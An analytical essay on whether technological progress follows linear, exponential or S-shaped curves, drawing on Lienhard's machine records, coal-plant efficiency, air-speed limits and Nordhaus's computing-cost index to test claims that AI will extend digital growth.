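# The acceleration of innovation from mechanical to digital technology, and whether its growth curves extend to AI

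## What the question is and how progress is measured

Engineers, economists and forecasters study technological progress by recording a technology's performance over time and identifying the curve it follows. According to a common account of the last century, machines such as engines, aircraft and power stations gained about as much speed or efficiency each decade as the decade before, while digital technology improves by a roughly constant percentage each year, so its gains are small at first and enormous later. People who accept this account expect artificial intelligence (AI), which runs on digital hardware, to continue the digital curve or steepen it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil is the best-known proponent of a strong version, in which the percentage itself keeps rising.

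That makes three claims: machines improved linearly, digital technology improves exponentially, and AI continues the digital curve. Each needs its own test, because any one of them could be false while the others are true. Machines may also have improved exponentially, by a small percentage each year. Digital technology may have improved faster or slower than a steady exponential. And an accurate curve for calculations per dollar would still not measure how fast computers gain the ability to do a lawyer's or a chemist's work.

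*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) reports that exponential improvement is not unique to information technology. In its cost records for 62 technologies, the costs of beer production and offshore gas pipelines also fall exponentially, and information technology differs only in its speed. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues therefore reject the usual view, for which they quote Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, who called exponential improvement rare and said that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model".

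### Choosing what to plot

A performance metric measures how well a technology does its job, such as its speed, fuel efficiency or calculations per dollar. No single metric captures a whole technology, since one car may be faster while another is cheaper. Nagy and colleagues used the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit because almost every product has a unit cost, and accepted that the unit itself changes over time. A transistor inside a modern chip, for example, differs from the separate transistor of the 1950s. AI researchers have had to invent metrics with no mechanical counterpart, such as the length of task that a system can complete with a 50% success rate.

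The mechanical engineer John Lienhard (1979) excluded size pursued for its own sake, such as turbine capacity or building height, from his measures of progress. He included well depths and altitude records because the people who set them also wanted oil or knowledge of the upper atmosphere. He considered a technology replaced rather than improved once a new development redefined the character of the device, as electrical timekeeping parts did to the mechanical clock.

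*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tracks functions instead of devices, so its record of calculating speed runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Lienhard's rule about replacement would split that record into several technologies, each with its own beginning and end. Comparing one device, such as the steam turbine, with one function, such as calculation by any means, is therefore biased in favour of the function from the start, because a function can outlast every device that performs it. This difference in how technologies are counted may explain part of the contrast between machines and computers.

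A frontier series keeps only the best value reached by each date. The 2011 paper uses such series, which are practical because researchers need to find only the record-holders, not every machine ever sold. However, a frontier series cannot fall, and it can sit well above what most users have. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, found that American coal plants have on average turned 32 to 34 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity since about 1960, while individual plants, which a frontier series would track, reached 40 percent during the 1960s.

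Even the choice of unit can change the shape of a growth curve. According to the IEEE Spectrum essay *Moore's Curse*, new American cars went from 13.5 miles per gallon in 1973 to 37 in 2014, or from 17.4 litres per 100 kilometres to 6.4. If miles per gallon rise by an equal amount each year, litres per 100 kilometres fall by less and less, so the same cars can show steady or slowing progress depending on the unit. Exponential change doesn't have this problem, because when a quantity grows exponentially, its reciprocal shrinks exponentially.

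### The curves

If performance grows by a fraction $r$ each year, it doubles every $\ln 2/\ln(1+r)$ years. At 2 percent the doubling time is 35 years, and at 40 percent it is just over two. Writers quote growth either as $r$ or as the continuously compounded rate $g = \ln(1+r)$, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, IEEE Spectrum equates a doubling every 18 months with growth of 46 percent a year, which is $g$. The corresponding $r$ is 59 percent.

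Charts of fast-growing quantities usually have a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on such an axis, and departures from it appear as bends.

| Curve | Formula | Percentage growth | On a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $y = a + bt$ | falls as $y$ rises | flattens gradually |
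| Exponential | $y = a e^{gt}$ | constant | straight |
| Superexponential (hyperbolic form) | $y = a/(t^* - t)^p$ | rises | bends upward |
| Logistic (S-curve) | $y = K/(1 + e^{-g(t - t_0)})$ | falls toward zero | straight at first, then level |

In the logistic formula, $K$ is the ceiling and $t_0$ is the date of the inflection point, when performance is half the ceiling and the yearly gain is largest. In the hyperbolic formula, $t^*$ is the date at which performance would become infinite. With $p = 1$ and $t^*$ 16 years away, performance doubles in eight years, then in four, then in two. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so a technology on a hyperbolic path must leave that path before $t^*$. Double exponential growth is a milder form of superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially but performance remains finite at every date.

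In 2011 Nagy and colleagues used a formula that covers most of this range:

$$y(t) = \bigl(1 + \lambda(\alpha + \beta t)\bigr)^{1/\lambda}$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives a straight line, letting $\lambda$ go to zero gives an exponential, and a negative $\lambda$ gives a hyperbola whose doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year. Fitting this formula lets an analyst estimate the shape from the data instead of assuming it. But when hyperbolas, double exponentials and pairs of exponentials joined at a break were fitted to six long records of information technology, goodness of fit could not show which was best. The curves lay close together over the years with data and diverged widely a few decades beyond them.

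### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began with *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), in which Gordon Moore reported that the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component was doubling about once a year. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he expected it to double every two years by the end of that decade. In its general form, Moore's law is the statement that any technology improves exponentially with time, at whatever rate.

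Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production rather than time. It is named after Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer who plotted the cost of aircraft in 1936. The law is $c = c_0 x^{-w}$, where $c$ is cost and $x$ is cumulative production, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by the fixed fraction $1 - 2^{-w}$.

Space launch is a current example of both, and it shows that the rate of improvement depends on how it is calculated. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, assembled more than 4,400 launches from 1960 to 2025 and found that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell by 21.2 percent with each doubling of the cumulative payload ($w \approx 0.34$). Fitting Moore's form to the same record gave a fall of 2.9 percent a year, with a slightly poorer fit. The end points alone, 87,023 dollars in 1960 and 3,868 in 2025, give a fall of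 4.7 percent a year. The fitted line uses every year, including the two decades after the Apollo programme when costs hardly moved, while the end-to-end figure uses only two.

The two laws also have different policy implications. Under Moore's law a government can only wait for progress, while under Wright's law it can apparently speed progress up by buying more units. The correlation behind Wright's law does not establish that higher production lowers costs, since a product that gets cheaper for some other reason will also sell more. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer observe that people have nonetheless often read the relationship as causal and used it to justify public support for an industry.

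### Slow exponentials and straight lines

If a machine improves by 2 percent a year for 30 years, its performance multiplies by 1.8. A straight line from the first value to the last is never more than about 4.5 percent above its actual performance, and few historical records of engines or crops are accurate enough to reveal a gap that small. If the machine improves by 40 percent a year instead, its performance multiplies by about 24,000 over the same period, and at the midpoint the straight line is about 78 times the actual value.

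Both are exponentials, and how curved each one looks depends on its total growth within the window. If performance multiplies by $G$ over the window, a straight line joining the ends is too high at the midpoint by a factor of $(G+1)/(2\sqrt{G})$. The annual rate matters only through its effect on $G$, so a technology growing at 40 percent a year looks just as straight over 21 months as one growing at 2 percent looks over 30 years. Over a full century, 2 percent annual growth multiplies performance by about 7, and the straight line is then 53 percent too high at the midpoint, a gap that decent data would show.

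The example is realistic, since IEEE Spectrum puts most gains in energy, materials and transport between 1.5 and 3 percent a year, with American corn yields rising 2 percent a year since 1950. Someone who watched such technologies over a working lifetime could reasonably call their progress linear, and the error would matter little for a long time. After 60 years, 2 percent exponential growth reaches 3.3 times the starting value, while a straight line extended from the first 30 years reaches 2.6 times.

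The same arithmetic weakens the reply to Gates. The 62 cost records that Nagy and colleagues used in 2013 span 10 to 39 years, and over 39 years a series growing at 2 percent a year departs from a straight line by less than 8 percent. The slow technologies in their data fit exponential improvement, but many would fit linear improvement nearly as well. The evidence for exponential improvement is much stronger for the fast ones. Deciding whether machines improved linearly requires records of a century or more, or a technology that improved a great deal in less time.

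### Early S-curves and exponentials

With fast technologies, the early part of a logistic curve can also be mistaken for an exponential. If $u = e^{g(t - t_0)}$, the logistic curve is $Ku/(1+u)$, where $K$ is its ceiling, and the exponential it initially follows is $Ku$. The ratio of the logistic to the exponential is $1/(1+u)$. When the logistic has reached a fraction $f = u/(1+u)$ of its ceiling, this ratio equals $1 - f$, so the logistic lies a fraction $f$ below the exponential. At 10 percent of the ceiling, the shortfall is 10 percent, which scatter in the measurements can easily hide, and the inflection point is only about 3.2 of the original doubling times away. For a technology that initially doubles every year, a forecaster could therefore see an unbroken exponential about three years before absolute growth peaks.

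The forecaster also cannot look up $f$, because that requires knowing the ceiling. The efficiency of coal plants shows how a ceiling can arise. The earliest plants converted less than 3 percent of their fuel's energy, and over some 80 years the American average rose more than tenfold before it levelled off. If the average had followed an exact logistic curve with a ceiling of 33 percent, it would have been only about 9 percent below the exponential when it stood at 3 percent. McNerney and colleagues attribute the standstill to turbines and boilers that already worked close to their best and to steeply diminishing returns from hotter, higher-pressure steam. The American average stopped well below the thermodynamic limit of typical designs, which is around 46 percent, and European and Japanese plants kept improving during the half-century when it stood still. It probably levelled off because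 a more efficient plant would have cost more to build than it saved in coal.

Moore identified a limit to the growth in components per chip before that growth slowed. By 1975 the count had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959 and was still doubling every year. Moore attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips, 32 to finer lines, and the remaining 100 or so to circuit and device designs that wasted less of the surface. He judged that better design could contribute at most another factor of four, so he forecast a slower doubling. He could not have reached that forecast from the plotted points alone. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* describes S-curves as compatible even with the record of transistors, and reports a view of technological growth as the sum of distinct subprocesses. On that view, a long exponential can be a series of S-curves, each starting before the last one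 flattens, and it continues only if engineers find the next one.

### Three meanings of progress

All of this concerns technical performance, one of three things people mean by progress. Another is economic effect, and its standard measure is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) calculates TFP by dividing an index of real output by an index of combined labour and capital inputs.

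Technical performance and economic effect can grow at very different rates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A. Productivity, output, and inputs* shows that total factor productivity (TFP) in US private nonfarm business grew by an average of 0.8 percent a year from 1987 to 2024, or about 34 percent in total. A quantity that doubled every two years would have multiplied about 370,000 times over the same period. Computers can be useful without raising TFP much, because TFP covers haircuts and house-building as well as chips, and because a firm that buys better computers adds to its measured capital, so part of the benefit is counted as an input.

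Scientific discovery is harder to measure than technical performance or economic effect because it has no natural unit. Researchers count papers, patents and scientists, or estimate how much effort a given improvement now takes. In the launch industry, dollars per kilogram to orbit measures technical performance, satellites' contribution to national output is an economic effect, and what a space telescope finds is scientific discovery. A tenfold fall in launch cost does not determine how much the other two change. A forecast that AI will continue the digital curve also needs to specify which quantity it means, since test scores, economic output and new scientific results may each follow a different curve.

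## Performance records of machines and energy technologies

Few technologies have records long enough to distinguish a straight line from a slow exponential. Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, collected 14 series, the longest of which follows mechanical clocks for more than five centuries. He included a technology only if perfecting it took more than a few inventions, engineers had clearly tried to raise the number he was plotting, and only ingenuity and the state of supporting technology limited them. He excluded size for its own sake. He called a technology complete once further inventions could no longer improve it indefinitely.

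His model is

$$\frac{Q}{Q_0} = n^{(t-t_0)/30}$$

where $Q$ is quality in year $t$, $Q_0$ is quality in the starting year $t_0$, and $n$ is the factor by which quality multiplies in 30 years. Thirty years is his estimate of an engineer's inventive working life. He assumed that people come to expect a certain percentage improvement per generation and neither demand nor absorb more. The yearly growth rate is $n^{1/30} - 1$, and the time constant, $T = 30/\ln n$, is the number of years in which quality multiplies by $e$, or about 2.7.

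| Technology and metric | Years | $n$ | Percent a year | Time constant (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clock, accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.95 | 2.3 | 45.1 |
| Steam power, thermal efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 32.6 |
| Human flight, maximum height | 1792–1961 | 2.64 | 3.3 | 31.0 |
| Land transport, speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86 | 2.1 | 48.5 |
| Well drilling, depth | 1841–1962 | 2.52 | 3.1 | 32.5 |
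| Refrigeration, inverse temperature | 1860–1936 | 21.5 | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| Diving vehicles, depth | 1865–1960 | 3.46 | 4.2 | 24.2 |
| Incandescent light, lumens per watt | 1880–1960 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 16.1 |
| Air transport, speed | 1884–1967 | 10.1 | 8.0 | 13 |
| Radio, broadcast frequency | 1896–1960 | 18,500 | 39 | 3.1 |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets, height | 1926–1957 | 807 | 25 | 4.5 |
| Particle accelerators, energy | 1930–1960 | 100,000 | 47 | 2.6 |

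The other two series cover computers and integrated circuits, whose time constants are a little over one year.

### Testing the straight line

These rates assume exponential growth, so they can't show that growth was exponential. A simple test is to draw a straight line on a logarithmic scale between two distant values in a series and compare it with a value in between.

Lienhard measured a clock's accuracy as the number of days it runs before it is wrong by one second. That number rose from about 0.001 in 1400 to 67 at the US Naval Observatory in 1904. If it had risen by the same amount each year, a clock in 1580 would have taken 24 days to be wrong by a second. The astronomer Tycho Brahe reported that clocks of that time were wrong by about 30 seconds a day, so the straight line overestimates their accuracy by a factor of about 700. Lienhard's exponential curve is off by a factor of three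 or four at most. A straight line also fits poorly if the unit is seconds of error per day, because it then predicts an error of over ten minutes a day in 1580.

The same test on three other series gives smaller but still large errors.

| Series | Ends of the straight line | Year checked | Straight line | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam efficiency | 0.63% in about 1742, 14.2% in 1843 | 1792 | 7.4% | 3.7% |
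| Land speed | 17 mph in 1803, 614 mph in 1965 | 1903 | 385 mph | 131 mph |
| Air speed | 39.5 mph in 1905, 2,070 mph in 1965 | 1925 | 716 mph | 233 mph |

Some of the data are doubtful. Lienhard's land series includes a speed of 112.5 mph for an American train, the Empire State Express, in 1893. According to a later essay from the University of Houston, only unofficial timers claimed that speed, and recorders on board showed 82 mph. The lower figure would put the train even further below the straight line.

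### How long a technology keeps its rate

Lienhard concluded that an established technology keeps improving at its own percentage rate until engineers complete or replace it. His best evidence is the land speed record, which grew by 2.1 percent a year from 1803 to 1903 and by 2.5 percent a year from 1903 to 1965. The two rates are similar even though the record passed from steam trains to an electric train and then to cars, and aircraft had become much faster.

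Record car speeds did not keep growing at that rate for long after his data ended. Guinness World Records' *Meet the fastest cars in the world* (2018) lists 634 mph for the British car Thrust 2 in 1983 and 763 mph for its successor, Thrust SSC, in 1997. Growth of 2.1 percent a year from 1965 would have produced about 1,190 mph by 1997 and about 2,170 mph by 2026. Scientific American reports that the 1997 record has stood for almost 30 years.

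Air speed grew less regularly, even in Lienhard's data. The speed of the fastest aeroplanes in his table rose from 39.5 mph in 1905 to 407 in 1931, or 9.4 percent a year, and then to 2,070 in 1965, or 4.9 percent a year. The percentage nearly halved while the yearly gain more than tripled, from 14 mph to 49, so growth was slower than exponential but faster than linear. Lienhard also counted rocket planes. *Aircraft Speed Records* lists 4,520 mph for the American X-15 in 1967, which raises growth after 1931 to 6.9 percent a year, closer to the earlier rate.

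Balloons are the weakest evidence he cited for his conclusion. In Paris in 1783, the altitude they reached rose from 84 feet on 15 October to 9,000 feet on 1 December, a time constant of ten days. Altitudes then hardly increased for well over a century, until fliers had breathing equipment in the twentieth century and altitudes climbed again. The average growth of 3.3 percent a year hides this unevenness.

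Lienhard could accommodate such cases because his rule applies only while people are motivated and limited only by ingenuity. But observers usually learn that a technology is complete, or that people have lost interest in it, by seeing its progress slow. The rule therefore describes steady growth well but is little help in predicting when that growth will end.

### Whether newer technologies improve faster

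Lienhard also found that time constants stayed near 40 years for technologies begun before about 1832 and shrank for later ones. In his fit, which has a correlation of 0.92, a technology's time constant is set when it begins, and later technologies have half the time constant of those begun 25 years earlier. He inferred that technology had begun to speed up its own development, and he extended the trend to inventions of the 1970s, which he expected to improve by a factor of $e$ every eight months.

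The trend toward shorter time constants holds even without electronics and accelerators. These have the shortest time constants, so including them could make a change in the kind of technology look like a trend over time. Wells, diving vehicles, aircraft and rockets, in order of starting date, have time constants of 32.5, 24.2, 13 and 4.5 years.

The choice of metric is a more serious problem. For refrigeration, Lienhard used the inverse of absolute temperature, which has no upper limit and he considered more fundamental. In 1860 the best machine cooled to 65 degrees below room temperature, and by 1933 physicists had reached 298 degrees below it, within a third of a degree of absolute zero. Measured in degrees, cooling improved by 2.1 percent a year, with a time constant of 48 years, the same as for land transport. Lienhard's metric gives 10.8 percent a year for essentially the same achievements.

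The records also differ in length. His clock series covers 520 years and his rocket series 31, so the newer technology is measured only in its early years, when growth from a tiny base is easiest. If the record is limited to seven weeks, balloons in 1783 improved faster than any of his later technologies.

Electric light is a direct counterexample. By Lienhard's fit, a technology begun in 1880 should have a time constant of about ten years, but his table gives 16. Growth at that rate from 1880 to 1960 would have multiplied lumens per watt about 140-fold. In the IEEE Spectrum essay, the environmental scientist Vaclav Smil calculated that the efficacy of indoor lighting rose 2.6 percent a year between 1881 and 2014, a gain of only 30-fold. That rate gives a time constant of 39 years, as slow as the technologies begun before 1832. Lienhard called the acceleration an "empirical fact", but 14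 hand-picked series with such different metrics and lengths can only suggest it.

### What stopped air speed

The fastest aeroplane that takes off under its own power is still the Lockheed SR-71, an American reconnaissance jet that reached 2,193 mph in 1976, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest speed for a manned aircraft*. That is 6 percent above the 1965 speed in Lienhard's table. Guinness leaves out the X-15 because another aircraft carried it aloft. Spacecraft go much faster, but Lienhard treated orbital vehicles as a replacement technology when he measured altitude, and the same rule excludes them from the speed series.

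Heat is one obstacle. Air that an aircraft brings to rest against its nose warms to

$$T_0 = T(1 + 0.2M^2)$$

where $T$ is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and $M$ is the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. In air at −56 °C, this gives about −25 °C for an airliner at Mach 0.85 and over 400 °C for the SR-71 at Mach 3.3. Bolt Flight's *The SR-71 Blackbird* describes the consequences: titanium, expensive and hard to work, made up more than 80 percent of the aircraft, and its panels leaked fuel on the ground because they sealed only after expanding in flight. Drag is another obstacle. At a given altitude it rises roughly with the square of speed, so a faster aircraft burns more fuel per mile and loses range.

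Smil estimated that the speed of intercontinental travel rose from about 35 km/h on the ocean liners of 1900 to 885 km/h on the Boeing 707 in 1958. The Boeing 787 cruises only a few percent faster than the 707. Concorde cruised at 1,320 mph and crossed the Atlantic in less than four hours, but *Speed Improvement Potential by Transport Mode*, from The Geography of Transport Systems, explains that airlines gave up supersonic service because they could hardly justify it financially. On short flights, airport congestion matters more than cruising speed, and overnight flights from the American East Coast already reach Europe at a convenient hour. Aircraft makers have concentrated on reducing fuel consumption instead, and many container ships now sail more slowly to save fuel. Lienhard had already noticed the weak demand for speed in 1979, when he wrote that starting, stopping and turning determined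 how quickly a person could travel.

Record speeds and ordinary service speeds can grow at very different rates. The land speed record of 1903 was about twice the speed of an express train, and the record of 1965 was about nine times a typical motorway limit of 110 km/h. Smil (2022), in *Explosive Power Beats Even Moore's Law*, compared express trains at 100 km/h with jetliners at 900 km/h over the whole twentieth century, which works out to growth of 2.2 percent a year, far below the 8 percent of Lienhard's air records. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Development of Operational Speed for Major Transport Modes, 1750-2020* shows that service speeds commonly rise quickly after a mode's introduction, then stay at a threshold until the mode becomes obsolete or new technology starts another rise.

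### Power plants near their limits

Efficiency cannot exceed 100 percent, whereas the physical limit on speed is far above any speed at which people travel. Lienhard's exponential curve for steam power efficiency, extended past 1850, would have reached 100 percent in 1911. The best plant in his table for 1902 was 26.8 percent efficient. He considered steam power complete and wrote that ingenuity could never again significantly improve its efficiency.

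The best coal plants have nonetheless become slightly more efficient since the 1960s, when they reached 40 percent. GE's *Supercritical Thinking* (2016) reports 47.5 percent at a plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, and Power Magazine reports 49.37 percent in a December 2022 test of the Pingshan II plant in China. Growth from 40 to 49.37 percent is about 0.4 percent a year, but the real rate may be lower, because the Pingshan figure leaves out the heat that water vapour carries up the chimney and the 1960s figure may include it. Averages can rise faster than records when a country replaces old plants. China's average coal-plant efficiency rose from 29.9 percent in 1995 to 40.6 percent in 2024, or 1.1 percent a year, according to figures published by APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum.

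Thermodynamics explains why further gains are small. No heat engine can convert more than the fraction

$$\eta_{\max} = 1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

of its heat into work, where $T_h$ is the temperature at which it takes in heat and $T_c$ the temperature at which it releases heat, both in kelvins. With steam at 600 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, the limit is 65 percent. Raising the steam to 630 °C, as in a unit under construction in China, adds only about one percentage point. Real plants fall well short of the limit, partly because the water absorbs much of its heat at lower temperatures. Hotter steam also requires stronger and more expensive alloys.

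The Pingshan II coal plant uses existing 600 °C-class materials, according to the International Centre for Sustainable Carbon's *Visiting the Pingshan Phase 2 power plant in Shenzhen China*. Part of its efficiency gain comes from double reheat, which sends the steam back to the boiler twice on its way through the turbines. Li Li, a manager at the company behind the project, told Power Magazine that the extra equipment and complexity are hard to justify now that gas plants are an alternative. China still pursues double reheat to burn less coal.

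### The coal price as a floor under cost

Once efficiency levels off, cost begins to depend on whatever engineers cannot improve. McNerney and colleagues traced this in American coal-fired electricity from 1882 to 2006. They calculated the cost of a kilowatt-hour as

$$TC = OM + \frac{P_{\text{coal}} + P_{\text{transport}}}{\rho\,\eta} + \frac{SC \cdot CRF}{CF \cdot 8760}$$

The first term is operation and maintenance. The second is fuel, which is the price of coal and its transport divided by both the energy in the coal ($\rho$) and the plant's efficiency ($\eta$). The third is capital, which is the construction cost per kilowatt ($SC$) times the share that the owner repays each year ($CRF$), divided by the hours of full output. Those hours are the capacity factor ($CF$) times the 8,760 hours in a year.

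Between 1902 and 1970, the cost of coal-fired electricity fell by 90 percent after inflation, or about 3.3 percent a year. Higher efficiency accounts for 55 percent of the decline, fuller use of the plants for 26 percent and cheaper construction for 12 percent. Coal itself became slightly more expensive. From 1970 to 2006, the cost of the electricity rose by 57 percent, mainly because construction became more expensive, partly due to pollution controls. Cost per kilowatt-hour does not measure air quality, so some of the apparent decline in performance was spending on cleaner air.

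The price of coal has moved up and down for about 130 years without a trend. McNerney and colleagues explain that if the price were predictable, speculators would buy or sell until it no longer was. Statistical tests could not reject a random walk, in which each year's change is independent of the last. It is hard to distinguish a random walk from a slow return to an average with such tests, but the argument depends only on coal not getting steadily cheaper.

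Fuel cost is inversely proportional to efficiency, so each additional percentage point of efficiency offsets less of the coal price. Raising efficiency from 3 to 6 percent halves the fuel cost, while raising it from 33 to 43 percent cuts it by only 23 percent. Once efficiency stops rising, the fuel cost follows the coal price, and the total cost of generation cannot fall below the fuel cost. In the decade to 1978, coal prices alone raised the cost of generation by 64 percent. This limit applies to electricity from coal, and other ways of generating electricity can cost less.

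Smil describes a similar limit on how far the cost of American rooftop solar power can fall in The Wall Street Journal's *Tech Progress Is Slowing Down* (2023). Panels had become so cheap that they made up only about 15 percent of the cost of a home system, so even free panels would have saved only that much. Most of the rest went on other equipment, labour, permits and taxes. The cost of the whole system fell by 55 percent from 2010 to 2015 and by 20 percent from 2015 to 2020, or by about 15 and then 4 percent a year.

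### Smil's slow rates and the best-fitting curve

Smil argues that microchips have given people false expectations of other technologies. By his figures, chip capacity has grown by about 35 percent a year since 1970. The efficiency of large steam turbines rose by about 1.5 percent a year over a century, and the energy needed to make steel fell by less than 2 percent a year over 70 years. The best battery of 1900 stored 25 watt-hours per kilogram, and the best widely used lithium-ion battery of 2022 stored 12 times as much, an increase of 2 percent a year. In the first two decades of this century, Asian rice harvests increased by 1 percent a year.

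He concludes that exponential growth has not taken place in farming, energy, transport or large engineering projects. His numbers show only that progress in these fields was slow, because a rate calculated from two end points cannot show whether growth between them was exponential. For batteries, exponential growth would give about 87 watt-hours per kilogram in 1961 and linear growth about 163, but he gives no intermediate value to compare with these figures.

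In long records with intermediate values, a straight line fits poorly, and a slow exponential fits the years of growth much better. An S-curve fits better still when the record follows a single kind of machine to the end of its development. Steam efficiency, aircraft speed and the service speed of most transport modes all grew roughly exponentially and then flattened, though none followed an exact logistic curve.

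Slow exponential growth in performance can continue when a new kind of machine takes over an old one's function. A combined-cycle plant, for example, burns gas in one turbine and uses the exhaust heat to make steam for another. Smil's growth rate for efficiency rises from 1.5 to 1.8 percent a year when the steam plants of 1900 are compared with the combined-cycle plants of 2000. In intercontinental travel, jets replaced ocean liners, but nothing has yet replaced the subsonic jet.

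Combined-cycle plants show why people describe mechanical progress as linear. The efficiency record stood at 60.75 percent when the German company Siemens announced a more efficient plant in *Lausward power plant to break three world records* (2012). GE Vernova gives 62.22 percent for a French plant in June 2016, and Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant* lists 64.18 percent for the British plant Keadby 2 in May 2024. The record has risen by about 0.3 percentage points a year, and a straight line fits the rise as well as any other curve. However, the total rise is less than 6 percent of the 2012 level, and thermodynamic limits prevent equal gains from continuing indefinitely.

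## Performance records of computing and communications

Storage, communication and calculation have improved much faster than most of the machines in Lienhard's table, and their records go back far enough to include punch cards and mechanical calculators. In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee compared these three functions with the storage, transport and conversion of energy. They published the part on information technology in 2006 and the part on energy in 2008.

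The storage records run from punch cards through magnetic tape to magnetic and optical disks. The communication records run from single cables to coaxial and optical cables, and the calculation records from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. Each function has a physical metric and an economic one. For calculation, these are millions of instructions per second and millions of instructions per second per dollar.

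Information technology improved by 19 to 37 percent a year, doubling its performance roughly every two to four years, while energy technology improved by 3 to 13 percent a year and took roughly 5 to 23 years to double. Koh and Magee described progress in both as exponential, with no jumps when one technology displaced another and no clear levelling off. However, they estimated the information rates by fitting one straight line to each series on a logarithmic axis. Like Lienhard's method, this assumes a constant percentage rate, so it cannot show that the rate was constant.

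### Calculation since 1850

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), by the economist William Nordhaus, traces computing performance back to calculation with pencil and paper, using data on 253 devices. Nordhaus measured computing power relative to a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. To estimate its cost, he spread each machine's price over its life, assuming 10 percent interest, 10 percent depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year, and added running costs.

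No single test suits both an adding machine and a personal computer, so Nordhaus combined several into one index. Up to about 1944 he used the time needed for an addition, then formulas that also count memory, and finally suites of programs that include chess and image recognition. Errors could accumulate where the tests were joined, so a colleague checked the index by timing a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. This put the machine at 470 billion times a person's computing power. The index gave 410 billion, a small difference over such a range.

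From 1850 to 2006, computing power grew about two trillion-fold and its inflation-adjusted cost fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Almost all of this happened after the Second World War. In a 1909 comparison by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk took nine minutes to do a task by hand and a minute and a half with an adding machine. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were only about ten times as fast as a skilled clerk. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan, averaging 75 seconds on a set of additions that took the American 120.

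A statistical test put the most likely break in the trend at 1944, though neighbouring years fit almost as well. Nordhaus gives continuously compounded rates, and the table shows the equivalent yearly growth in computing power per dollar.

| Period | Growth a year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 |
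| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 |

The margin of error on the first rate includes zero. Nordhaus found performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the performance and price data reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates of an early machine's performance can differ by a factor of three. When performance improves tenfold in total, an exponential and a straight line between the same end points never differ by more than a factor of 1.9. The pre-war data are therefore too crude to show whether mechanical calculation improved linearly or exponentially, though they do show that it improved slowly.

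Nordhaus attributes the break to the move from mechanical calculators to electronic computers with stored programs. By contrast, the essay *moores law over 125 years* (2023) describes computation as a pure exponential that bridges the S-curves of successive technologies, with no meaningful change in trajectory from the Great Depression or the world wars. Economic shocks may well not have changed the trend, but a constant rate is hard to reconcile with costs that hardly fell before 1945 and then fell quickly in every decade after.

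The post-war rate declined for three decades, then more than quadrupled, and Nordhaus left the cause of the slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s as an open question. Measured growth also depends on what is priced. His measure of computing power per dollar grew by about 66 percent a year from 1969 to 2005, while the official American price index for computers and related equipment implies only about 21 percent. The two differ partly because people buy computers for more than computing. In late 2005, a Dell computer that cost 809 dollars contained a 218-dollar processor, and the rest of the money went on disks, software, assembly and other parts that probably improved more slowly.

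### Shrinking doubling times

Nagy and colleagues tested Koh and Magee's six information series for a constant rate in 2011. Their general formula for growth, $y(t) = (1 + \lambda(\alpha + \beta t))^{1/\lambda}$, has a shape parameter, $\lambda$, that controls how the doubling time changes. At any moment the doubling time is

$$D(t) = \frac{\ln 2}{\beta}\bigl(1 + \lambda(\alpha + \beta t)\bigr)$$

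so it changes by $\lambda \ln 2$ every year and stays constant only if $\lambda$ is zero. If $\lambda$ were −0.3, for example, the doubling time would shrink by about 0.2 years each year.

Nagy and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ separately for each series. A record that lies above the trend one year will probably lie above it the next year too. Ordinary regression instead treats every point as independent evidence, which can make a trend look more certain than it is, so they allowed errors in nearby years to be correlated. Even then, the 95 percent confidence interval for $\lambda$ was entirely below zero in all six series. They therefore rejected an exponential trend with a constant rate for storage, bandwidth and calculation.

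Their second alternative was a pair of exponentials joined at a date that the data choose:

$$\log y = \alpha + \beta t + \gamma \max(0,\, t - \tau)$$

The growth rate is $\beta$ before the year $\tau$ and $\beta + \gamma$ after it. Nordhaus described this kind of break, and it also fits all six series significantly better than a single exponential.

They compared the two alternatives using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes each extra parameter. The joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in every series except bandwidth in kilobits per second, five of the six, but the differences were too small to rank the curves. Both curves start shallow and end steep on a logarithmic axis, so only accurate data from around the bend can show whether the slope changed gradually or all at once, and the historical series are missing many years.

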